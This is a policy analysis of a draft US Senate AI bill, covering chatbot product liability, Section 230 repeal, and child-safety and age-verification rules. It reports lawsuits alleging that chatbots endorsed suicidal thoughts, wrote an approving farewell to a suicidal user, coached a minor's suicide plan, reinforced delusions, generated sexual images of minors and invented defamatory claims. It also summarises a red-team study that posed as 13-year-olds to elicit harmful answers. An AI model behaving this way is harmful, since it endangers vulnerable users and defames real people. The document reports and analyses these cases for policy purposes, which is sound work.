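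The most important early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims of negligence and failure to warn to proceed. Accounts differ on how the judge treated the company's free speech defense. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes only caution about extending that protection at an early stage of the case, which would leave the defense open for later cases. The parties settled after the ruling, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

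The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes strict liability and negligence claims against the company, each for both defective design and failure to warn. These four claims closely match three of the grounds in Title VII, so the draft would not introduce an unfamiliar theory of liability. OpenAI's defense concentrates on causation. The company argued that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The same dispute would arise under Title VII, which also requires proximate cause.

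Adults and their families have sued too. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, discusses the death of Zane Shamblin. ChatGPT wrote him an approving farewell after he indicated that he was about to end his life. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. Coordination makes such cases easier to manage but is not a ruling on their merits.

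The group was still growing in October, when Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, filed three more suits and expected them to join the group. One concerns a 15-year-old who died. The other two are on behalf of surviving users who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. In November, a North Carolina couple's suit against Google reached federal court in California. They allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter on a suicide plan, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

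Other cases go beyond self-harm. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal case proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling concerned overlap with parallel state cases, which the judge found would not resolve every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

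Suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the hardest question of foreseeability. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, a widow told the court that the First Amendment did not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Title I would not have protected her husband because he was not the user. Title VII could apply, but she would still have to prove that ChatGPT was a proximate cause of a crime that another person chose to commit.

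By late 2026, plaintiffs had shown that product liability claims over chatbots could survive an early attempt to dismiss them. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) adds that courts had rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots. Neither the *Garcia* ruling nor the procedural rulings in the OpenAI cases found a company liable. Title VII of the draft would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but juries would still have to decide whether it was defective and caused the harm, and judges would have to decide how far the Constitution protects its output.

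### Does a federal claim break with Erie?

Injured people in the United States normally bring product liability claims under state law, even in federal court. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that a separate federal claim departs from this tradition. It cites *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*, a 1938 case in which the Supreme Court held that "there is no federal general common law". Common law consists of rules that judges develop case by case.

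Before *Erie*, federal judges hearing disputes between citizens of different states often applied general rules of their own making. In *Erie*, the Supreme Court told them to apply state law instead, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress governs. Title VII would be an act of Congress, so *Erie* would not prevent federal judges from applying it.

The objection has some support in another passage of *Erie*, where the Supreme Court denied that Congress may declare rules of common law for the states, including tort law. But Congress created a federal negligence claim for railroad workers in 1908, the Court upheld it in 1912 under Congress's power over interstate commerce, and the claim survived *Erie*. AI systems that companies sell or offer online across state lines fall well within the same power. Blackburn's draft omits the AI LEAD Act's findings that linked its rules to interstate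 commerce, which removes some useful support but would be unlikely to make the law unconstitutional.

*Erie* is therefore a weak legal argument against Title VII, although the foundation's point about tradition is still a strong policy argument. Federal judges would have to decide what "manifestly unreasonable" means, and state decisions could guide but not bind them. Title VII overrides state law only where the two conflict, so a family could often bring both federal and state claims over the same death, and companies would not necessarily have a single standard to meet.

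### Innovation and open models

The foundation lists the draft's "new private rights of action" among the provisions it expects to do "incalculable harm" to American AI, but it calls the liability provisions a "mixed bag" and does not estimate their cost. Barnes & Thornburg sees a tension between the draft's talk of innovation and the litigation it would create. Latham & Watkins advises companies to review their testing, documentation, insurance and supplier contracts in case the rules become law. Large AI companies can absorb this work more easily than startups can.

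Supporters reply that the people who get hurt now bear the costs. Durbin and Hawley argue in a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safety and that innovation and safety "are not mutually exclusive". Durbin urged the companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", according to a release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* also lists among the bill's backers the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which sues AI companies. Both groups have experience with injured clients and a professional interest in more lawsuits.

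Neither side offers figures for the added burden. Chatbot companies already have to defend claims for death and psychological injury under state law, so a federal version of those claims would probably change less than critics imply. The bigger changes would come from claims for financial loss, the ban on arbitration clauses and the award of legal fees. Together these could make it worthwhile for lawyers to take on many small claims as a group.

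Title VII has no exemption for open models, whose developers publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output) so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Strict liability applies at the time of "sale or distribution", which includes distribution for free.

The protection for developers whose products others modify would also do little for open models. It covers only harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification, and a change does not count as substantial if the developer authorized or reasonably anticipated it. Open licenses typically authorize modification in general terms. If someone removed an open model's safeguards and used it to run a dangerous counseling service, a victim could argue that the original developer had permitted the change. The developer could answer that its general permission did not cover removing the safeguards. A license that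 forbade specific dangerous uses would strengthen this defense, but many developers would consider it less open.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the original developer liable. Whoever removed the safeguards may be anonymous or have no money, and the original developer chose to release a model that it could not recall. But a university lab or a volunteer project would face the same strict liability as a large company, without revenue to pay for insurance. Open developers would be better off in one respect, because a warning claim depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product left its control. For downloaded weights, that is the day of release, so risks that were unforeseeable then would not count.

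Deployers would have their own reason to avoid some open models. An American clinic that ran a foreign model on its own computers could be held liable in the developer's place if the developer could not be brought to court. Requiring foreign developers to register would reduce that risk only for models whose developers complied. A court order against further deployment could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

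## Repeal of Section 230

Titles I and VII would create new grounds for suing AI companies. Title III would repeal Section 230, a defense that almost every American website, app and forum relies on. The effect on AI companies is less clear, because Section 230 protects a service only from liability for what other people post, and a chatbot writes its own replies.

### The two protections

The first protection in *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* forbids courts to treat an online service, or anyone using one, as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Meta. The second protection covers moderation. Under *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), a service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable",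 even if the Constitution protects that material.

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two court rulings in New York. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, which did not review the posts in its forums, to a bookshop that could not be liable for a libel it didn't know about. In 1995 a state court treated Prodigy, which moderated its forums, as a publisher responsible for whatever it left up. The rulings made it safer for services not to moderate at all, and Section 230 removed that incentive. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the first protection broadly, so that a service keeps it even after someone reports a post as false. Holmes's overview for Congress, *Section 230*, calls the case influential and notes that courts have since used the law to stop many kinds of lawsuits and to displace state laws that would make services liable for other people's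 content.

Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and it doesn't cover content that a service is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes a ruling on these grounds against the data company LiveRamp, over dossiers about people that it offered for sale.

### From reform to repeal

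The December outline from Senator Blackburn's office kept Section 230 but added a "Bad Samaritan" exception for platforms that "purposefully facilitate or solicit third-party content that violates federal criminal law". A forum owner who invited people to trade stolen card numbers would have lost the protection from civil suits, while an owner who had not encouraged the trades would have kept it. The outline also proposed that services tell users about parental controls, which Section 230 already requires them to do for customers.

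Title III repeals all of Section 230, including that notice, without replacing it. Most of the title amends other laws that borrow definitions from Section 230, but some of these amendments change more than definitions. The draft would strike a rule that stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments against online services when Section 230 would have protected them. A separate rule that tests such judgments against American free speech standards would remain. The draft would also delete clauses in two other laws, one on records of sexually explicit material and one on online drug sales. Both laws exempt services that host material without selecting or altering it, and the clauses specify that deleting a post does not count as selection. Without them, a site might lose the exemption because it moderated, a smaller version of the problem Prodigy faced.

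As worded, the two-year delay before repeal covers only "the amendments made by this section", so someone could argue that the repeal itself is not an amendment and takes effect on the Act's earlier default date. Courts would probably reject this reading, but adding one word to the draft would rule it out. The draft also leaves unclear whether a service would become liable for old posts still online on the day of repeal.

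Title III copies the *Sunset Section 230 Act* clause for clause. Senators Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Dick Durbin had earlier planned a bill to end Section 230 on 1 January 2027, and Blackburn had signed on, according to The Decoder's *New bipartisan bill threatens to sunset key internet platform protection law*. They introduced the present version as *S. 3546* (2025) on 17 December 2025, with five sponsors from each party, including Blackburn. It went to committee the same day, and BillTrack50's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) lists no later step. Two days after the bill was introduced, Blackburn's office published an outline of her AI proposal that kept Section 230's immunity. The March draft instead adopts the full repeal she had already sponsored.

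Some of its sponsors see repeal partly as a way to pressure tech companies into negotiating. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the companies to "either negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever" in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Senator Durbin's office. The two-year delay would leave time for negotiations, but the repeal would go ahead if they failed.

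### Whether a chatbot's own output was ever protected

Most people who have taken a public position think Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during oral argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said that to qualify for protection, a service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", as Reason reports. *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, reaches the same conclusion. All of them rely on the word "another" in the statute, because a chatbot's sentences come from the chatbot, not from another person.

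AI companies could argue that a chatbot only recombines what other people wrote in its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this argument should fail when the victim can prove that the false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it. That is convincing for claims the chatbot invented, but it doesn't settle cases in which the chatbot got the claim from an existing source.

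No court had clearly decided the point by August 2026, when the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), called the treatment of AI tools that summarize or transform content "an issue of first impression". Stan's statement, quoted earlier, that courts had rejected the defense for chatbots therefore goes too far. In the best-known cases, the companies did not rely on the defense. Character.AI never raised Section 230 in the *Garcia* case, according to Fortune (2025). In the Delaware suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, Judge Adams, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), lists Google's three arguments for dismissal, which concern damages, publication and intent. Google assumed, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The companies may think the defense would fail, or they may prefer not to risk a ruling that would bind them later.

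Courts have ruled more often on AI tools that work with content from users or advertisers, and the results vary with what the tool does:

- **Moderation:** In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts.
- **Rewriting:** In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court let claims proceed over AI tools that enhanced or revised advertisements. Whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its protection was a question of fact.
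- **Recommendation:** In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover the algorithm that showed a child a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge". Other appeals courts had protected recommendation algorithms.

*Bouck* is only an early ruling. The judge accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the decision does not bind other courts (Katten, *Kattison Avenue Newsletter*, 2026).

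Three teenagers from Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, are suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller, in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026), expects the suit to test Section 230. Grok made the images that caused the harm, which is a good reason to treat xAI as at least partly their creator, though xAI could argue that a user supplied the photos and the requests.

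### One false accusation in three forms

Suppose a former patient falsely writes on a local forum that a dentist lost her license for stealing painkillers. Today she can sue the patient but not the forum, even if the forum refused to remove the post after she reported it. After repeal, the forum's liability would depend on state defamation law. A court would probably hold the forum liable if the forum knew, or had good reason to know, that the post was false. It might also follow the Prodigy ruling and treat a moderated forum as a publisher from the start. Most forums would avoid the risk by deleting the post as soon as she complained.

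If the forum adds an AI summary telling visitors that the dentist "reportedly lost her license over stolen painkillers", it could argue that the accusation still comes from the patient. The dentist could answer that the AI selected the accusation from many comments and reworded it, and Crowell & Moring warn that a summary of user reviews may count as new content. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) describes a related problem on X, where users ask Grok to check viral fakes that X hosts. Repeal would end the argument over who provided the information. Under ordinary defamation law, anyone who repeats a libel can be as liable as the person who started it, so the forum would need another defense, such as having taken reasonable care.

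In the third case, someone asks a chatbot about the dentist, and the chatbot itself generates the false claim of theft. Section 230 probably gives the company no defense today, so repeal would change little. The dentist would still have to prove that the company was at fault, which can be difficult. In 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation rules and ruled for OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because of the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce such errors, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains.

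In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich classified Google's AI search summaries as the company's own content and ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers through them, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims In Its AI Overviews* (2026). The dispute is closer to the third case than to the second, because the summaries made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

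Repeal would therefore change less when the AI contributes more to a statement. The biggest effect on AI would be indirect, through platforms that host what people make with it. Section 230 now protects a social network that hosts a user's deepfake just as it protects one that hosts a typed insult, and repeal would end that protection. If Congress only wanted to make sure that chatbot companies cannot claim immunity, it could pass a much narrower bill, such as the one Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230.

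### The arguments for repeal

The bill's sponsors argue that Section 230 keeps victims out of court. Durbin's office cites blackmail with sexual images, which has driven some victims to suicide within hours, and says their families cannot sue the platforms the criminals used. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, adds that Congress wrote the law for small companies, some of which are now worth trillions of dollars. She says people injured online should be able to sue, as people injured by nearly any other product can.

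Repeal would remove a defense, but these families would still need to prove that the platform acted unlawfully and that this caused the harm. Some plaintiffs already get past Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its users' posts. In August 2026 a New Mexico court held that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features, according to Crowell & Moring's second *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). In Los Angeles, a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. But Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Sponsors can fairly reply that victims should not have to design their claims around an immunity and then risk losing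 because of it after a trial.

Blackburn gave a different reason when she sponsored the bill, saying that companies use Section 230 to "censor conservative voices". Repeal would end the protection for good-faith removal, which would make it easier for a banned user to sue for breach of contract, for example. But it would not oblige platforms to carry anyone's posts, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment generally protects a platform's choices about what to show. Repeal would also make it riskier for platforms to leave disputed posts up. It therefore seems more likely to satisfy most of her fellow sponsors, who want platforms to remove more, than Blackburn, who wants them to remove less.

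### The arguments against repeal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects that repeal would lead platforms to remove too much. EFF (2023) notes that YouTube users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute in 2022, far too much for people to check in advance. Platforms would rely on automated filters, which also catch lawful work by journalists and human rights activists, and smaller sites without such tools would close or stop hosting users' posts. Supporters of repeal could reply that platforms already filter heavily, and that a rule like the one in the CompuServe case would make them liable only for what they know about. Such a rule would help, but anyone who disliked an accurate review could complain about it and expect the site to remove it. Title III doesn't guarantee this rule, since each state's courts would choose their own.

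Small sites also worry about legal costs. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argues that the main benefit of Section 230 is getting baseless suits dismissed early, before they become expensive. A federal appeals court in California recently weakened that benefit. Judge Nguyen held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial court's refusal to dismiss claims under Section 230. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) called this a huge deal, and Cope warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that services "big and small" would find early dismissal harder to get.

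Courts still dismiss some suits early, though. In September 2026 a California judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss a suit against Google over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its store, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. After repeal, services could use state laws that provide for quick dismissal of suits over protected speech, but not every state has such a law. Congress could meet much of this objection by exempting small sites, but Title III does not exempt them.

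Supporters can also point out that the First Amendment would still apply. Public figures suing for libel would still have to meet the Supreme Court's strict test of fault, and a state could not punish a site for a libel that the site had no reason to suspect. These protections matter, but they often depend on what the company knew, which may take months of document requests to establish. They may also be narrower than platforms hope. In August 2026, in *Meta v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California refused to treat personalized feeds as the platforms' own speech and compared them to "dumb pipes". Crowell & Moring reasons that such a feed should then qualify for Section 230, because it carries other people's speech. After repeal, the feed could have neither First Amendment nor Section 230 protection. The platforms have appealed the ruling.

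Repeal would also give states more power, even though Blackburn presents the draft as "one federal rulebook". Opponents of a California law on election deepfakes argued that it violated both the First Amendment and Section 230, and a federal judge struck it down, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Without Section 230, opponents of a similar state law would have only the constitutional argument, unless another federal law overrode the state law.

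## Rules for children on platforms and chatbots

Title IV, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), would mainly regulate social media, games and video. It would protect people under 17 but wouldn't require platforms to check anyone's age. Title V, the GUARD Act, would regulate chatbots. It would protect people under 18, partly by keeping them away from some chatbots, and would require chatbot companies to check every user's age.

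### Services that Title IV covers

Section 411 of the draft U.S. Senate bill defines a "covered platform" as an online platform, online video game, messaging application or video streaming service that someone under 17 uses or is reasonably likely to use. Instagram, Roblox and YouTube clearly qualify. The bill exempts email, ordinary text messaging, most video calls, nonprofit organizations, schools, libraries, news sites and business software. A streaming service that chooses its own programs, as Netflix does, would need fewer controls.

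A stand-alone chatbot such as ChatGPT probably falls outside the definition. An "online platform" is a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content", and a chatbot mostly provides its own replies to one person. The draft doesn't define "messaging application", so the FTC could try to apply that term to a chatbot because people exchange messages with it. But the exemption for text messaging describes messages that go from a sender to a recipient, which suggests the drafters were thinking of communication between people.

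Character.AI is harder to classify because its users create characters and share them with one another. The FTC could argue that the app is mainly a forum for those characters. The company would answer that people spend their time talking to the characters, and that its model writes the characters' replies.

When a company puts a chatbot inside a covered platform, as Meta does with its assistant on Instagram, the chatbot counts as a "design feature" of the platform if it encourages minors to visit more often or stay longer. Title IV then applies to it. Title IV might not cover the same assistant in its own app, but Title I's duty of care for chatbot developers would apply in both places.

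### The seven harms

Section 412 would require covered platforms to take reasonable care "in the creation and implementation of any design feature" to prevent and mitigate seven kinds of harm to minors:

1. Eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behavior
2. Depression and anxiety, if the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and the condition is related to compulsive use
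3. Patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
4. Physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity
5. Sexual exploitation and abuse
6. The distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
7. Financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

As in Title I, the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, and the design feature must contribute to it. Design features include infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases, filters that alter a person's appearance, and recommendation systems that use personal data to increase minors' activity. "Compulsive usage" means persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, eating or learning.

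The duty doesn't require a platform to stop minors from "deliberately and independently searching for, or specifically requesting, content". If a 15-year-old searches for an extreme diet on a video app and watches the first result, Title IV would not require the app to hide that video. The duty does apply if autoplay then shows her extreme diet videos all evening, because the app chose those videos.

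The drafters had a constitutional reason to draw the line there. A law that made platforms hide lawful posts about dieting would restrict speech because of its subject, which courts rarely allow. A rule about autoplay looks more like ordinary product safety regulation. Critics can fairly object that the two are hard to separate, because whether autoplay contributes to an eating disorder depends on what the videos are about. To prevent the first harm on the list, a platform therefore has to consider their content. The objection is weaker for the third harm, because autoplay can keep a child awake late at night whatever the subject of the videos.

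Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care in section 412. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards, disclosures and audits described below, but they could not use a breach of the duty to establish liability under their own state's law. KOSA's sponsors removed state enforcement of the duty from an earlier version of that bill in February 2024, after LGBTQ groups warned that a hostile attorney general could use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. Several of those groups then dropped their opposition. The change makes political misuse by states less likely, but leaves the title's broadest protection dependent on the priorities of one federal agency.

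### Default settings, parental tools and audits

The safeguards in section 413 apply only to users whom the platform "knows" to be minors. Knowledge includes what a platform should infer from "objective circumstances", such as a profile that names the user's middle school. Platforms would not have to verify ages or collect new age data, but a company worried about what the FTC would later infer might check everyone's age anyway. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026) reports that civil liberties groups have long objected to bills that encourage age verification as well as those that require it.

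A platform would have to give known minors its most protective settings by default. These would limit who can contact them, hide their personal data, restrict location sharing and curb features such as infinite scrolling. Minors could also replace personalized recommendations with a chronological feed. Their parents could restrict purchases, and could see and limit total time on the platform. Parents of children under 13 could change privacy and account settings, while parents of 13- to 16-year-olds could only view them. The section does not require platforms to show parents a minor's messages or searches, which protects a teenager seeking help with abuse at home.

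A platform that averages more than 10 million monthly US users would have 10 days to give a substantive response to a report of harm to a minor, and a smaller one would have 21 days. If the threat to safety was imminent, a platform of either size would have to act as promptly as needed. For other reports, the draft sets no deadline for fixing the problem.

Platforms above the same size that are mainly forums for user content would also have to publish a yearly report based on an independent audit. The report would give the number of known minors on the platform, the mean and median time they spend there, and an evaluation of how well the safeguards work. Because the count includes only minors the platform knows about, a company that learned less about its users would report fewer minors. The draft partly corrects for this by directing auditors to consider signs of a user's age other than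 the age the user declares.

Section 416 would ban "market or product-focused research" on children the platform knows to be under 13, and would require a parent's verifiable consent for research on those aged 13 to 16. The draft doesn't define the quoted phrase. The ban is presumably aimed at companies that study how to hold children's attention, but it could also cover a test of whether turning off nighttime notifications helps 12-year-olds sleep. Some of the best-known evidence behind KOSA came from Instagram's own research on teenage girls, which the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. Similar research would need parents' consent under the draft, which teenagers with the most trouble at home might be the least likely to get.

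A separate part of Title IV applies to users of every age. An online platform that ranks content using data people did not provide for that purpose, such as browsing history, would have to offer a version that does not use such data, at no extra charge. That version could still use search terms and the accounts a person follows. Travel review sites would be exempt.

### Title V's age checks and companion ban

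Title V covers anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States, with no exemption for small companies or nonprofits. Every user would need an account. When the title took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved their age, then review verified accounts periodically. A company could ask for a government ID or use another "commercially reasonable" method that reliably identifies adults and keeps minors away from AI companions, but it could not rely on users typing in a birth date.

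One clause would make age checks more intrusive than they sound, because it requires companies to subject each user to every verification measure in their process. Many systems estimate age from a photo and ask for an ID only if the result is close to the limit. Read literally, the clause would force companies that use both methods to apply both to everyone. Another clause forbids companies to share age data with "any other entity", although the title also lets them hire outside firms to do the checking. A company might comply by having the outside firm collect the data itself and send back only a yes or no.

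Companies would have to bar minors from AI companions, even if a parent consents. The draft defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" the simulation of "interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication".

Other rules protect adults as well. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is an AI system at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. It could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It would also have to state, at the start of each conversation and regularly after that, that it "does not provide medical, legal, financial, or psychological services". This requirement would apply even to chatbots sold for counseling.

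Section 502 would create two federal offenses, each with a fine of up to $100,000 and no prison term. The first is designing, developing or offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of leading minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct, or to create or send sexual images. The second covers chatbots that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent violence, whatever the user's age. The US attorney general could also sue for civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation of the rules on accounts, age checks, disclosures and companions.

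The first offense could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Any general chatbot carries a small risk that a determined user will get past its filters. A developer that tests its model and finds one failure in a million conversations knows about this risk, while a developer that never tested may not. A court might call deliberate ignorance reckless or decide that only a substantial risk counts, but the draft would be safer if it included the word "substantial".

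### From homework to emotional support

Suppose a 16-year-old without a driver's license wants to use a general chatbot for algebra. She must first create an account and go through the age check. The draft doesn't specify how someone proves that she is a minor, or whether a company may treat anyone who can't prove adulthood as a minor. If companies may do this, she can use the chatbot for homework as long as it is not an AI companion.

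A few months later her parents separate, and she starts writing to the chatbot late at night. It comforts her, remembers earlier conversations and asks how she slept. The software hasn't changed, and because the definition depends on what the chatbot "is designed to" do, her new use of it cannot by itself make it a companion. If it is a companion now, it was one from the beginning, and the company should have kept her from using it even for algebra.

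The company would argue that it built a general assistant and that sympathy is incidental. The government could point to the assistant's memory, lifelike voices and advertising, and to any training that made its replies warmer. It could add that "facilitate" is an easy standard to meet. On that argument, a company that trained its model to respond better to distressed teenagers would be giving the government evidence that the model is a companion.

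A cautious company might block minors altogether or give them a version that refuses emotional conversations. With the second option, a girl could still get help with homework but couldn't talk about her feelings at night. Referring her to a crisis line would help if she were suicidal, but less so if she were only lonely.

If a girl under 17 used a chatbot, Title I's duty of care would apply throughout. Title IV would probably apply only if she used the chatbot inside a covered platform, which would then have to limit features that keep her online. At 17 she would lose Title IV's protection, but Title V would bar her from AI companions until she turned 18.

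The best-known lawsuit over a teenager's death followed a similar course. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents' complaint against OpenAI. A ban on only dedicated companion apps might therefore not have covered ChatGPT, but a ban that did would take a common study tool away from minors.

### Evidence on minors and companions

Surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots, but estimates of how many use them for company differ. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI companion instead of a person.

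The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in September and October 2025. About two-thirds used chatbots, and 54% had used them for schoolwork, but only 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. ChatGPT reached 59% of the teenagers and Character.AI only 9%. The two surveys asked different questions, and some teenagers may count a general assistant as a companion if they chat with it. Pew's figures suggest that a ban limited to specialized companion apps would affect a fairly small group.

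Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for a study in *JAMA Network Open* (2025). About 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. Users can't always tell, however, whether advice that felt helpful was good.

Most of the evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes Juliana Peralta, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that supports the GUARD Act, blames chatbots for encouraging Raine and 14-year-old Sewell Setzer to harm themselves. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and the lawsuit over Setzer's death ended in a settlement. These cases are good reason to investigate and to impose safeguards, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs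 or whether chatbots raise or lower the overall risk of suicide.

For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then repeated 60 prompts through OpenAI's interface for developers and rated 53% of the 1,200 responses as harmful. The researchers chose the prompts to probe for weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations produce harmful responses, and it describes a model from 2025. The tests do show that a chatbot could give minors dangerous answers even if it was a general assistant rather than a companion.

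Experiments on the emotional effects of chatbots have mostly involved adults. In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 adults in 2025, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned participants to different types of chatbot and conversation but let them decide how long to chat, so loneliness could have led to heavier use instead of the reverse. None of these studies measured whether minors are safer when kept away from companion chatbots.

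### Accuracy and privacy of age checks

Title V's age limit of 18 is hard to enforce with software that estimates age from a face. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs on about 11.5 million government photos. The best were off by roughly three years on average for some kinds of photo, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces. In Australia, ABC News reported in June 2025 that software in a government trial had estimated school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. With errors of this size, the software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, so companies would have to wrongly admit some minors or send many young adults for a second check.

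IDs are more accurate, but EFF, the digital rights group, notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID and that others may give up chatbots to protect their privacy. EFF's *Amending AB 1709 Doesn't Fix It* (2026), about a California social media bill, warns that collections of ID documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. Many of the photos had been submitted in disputes over age.

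Title V addresses part of this concern by requiring encryption, limiting collection to what is necessary and banning the sale of age data, which would reduce the damage from a breach. But companies could keep the data as long as "reasonably necessary" to comply with the title. Because the title also requires periodic checks, some companies might use them as a reason to keep the data indefinitely. A stricter rule could require companies to delete the document used to check age and keep only the result.

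### Free speech and parents' choices

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) when it upheld a Texas law that requires them on websites with a large share of sexual material. The Court applied a moderately demanding test because minors have no constitutional right to see material that is obscene for them. Most chatbot conversations don't involve such material, and Title V would make adults prove their age before asking for a recipe or discussing politics, so a court might well apply a stricter test.

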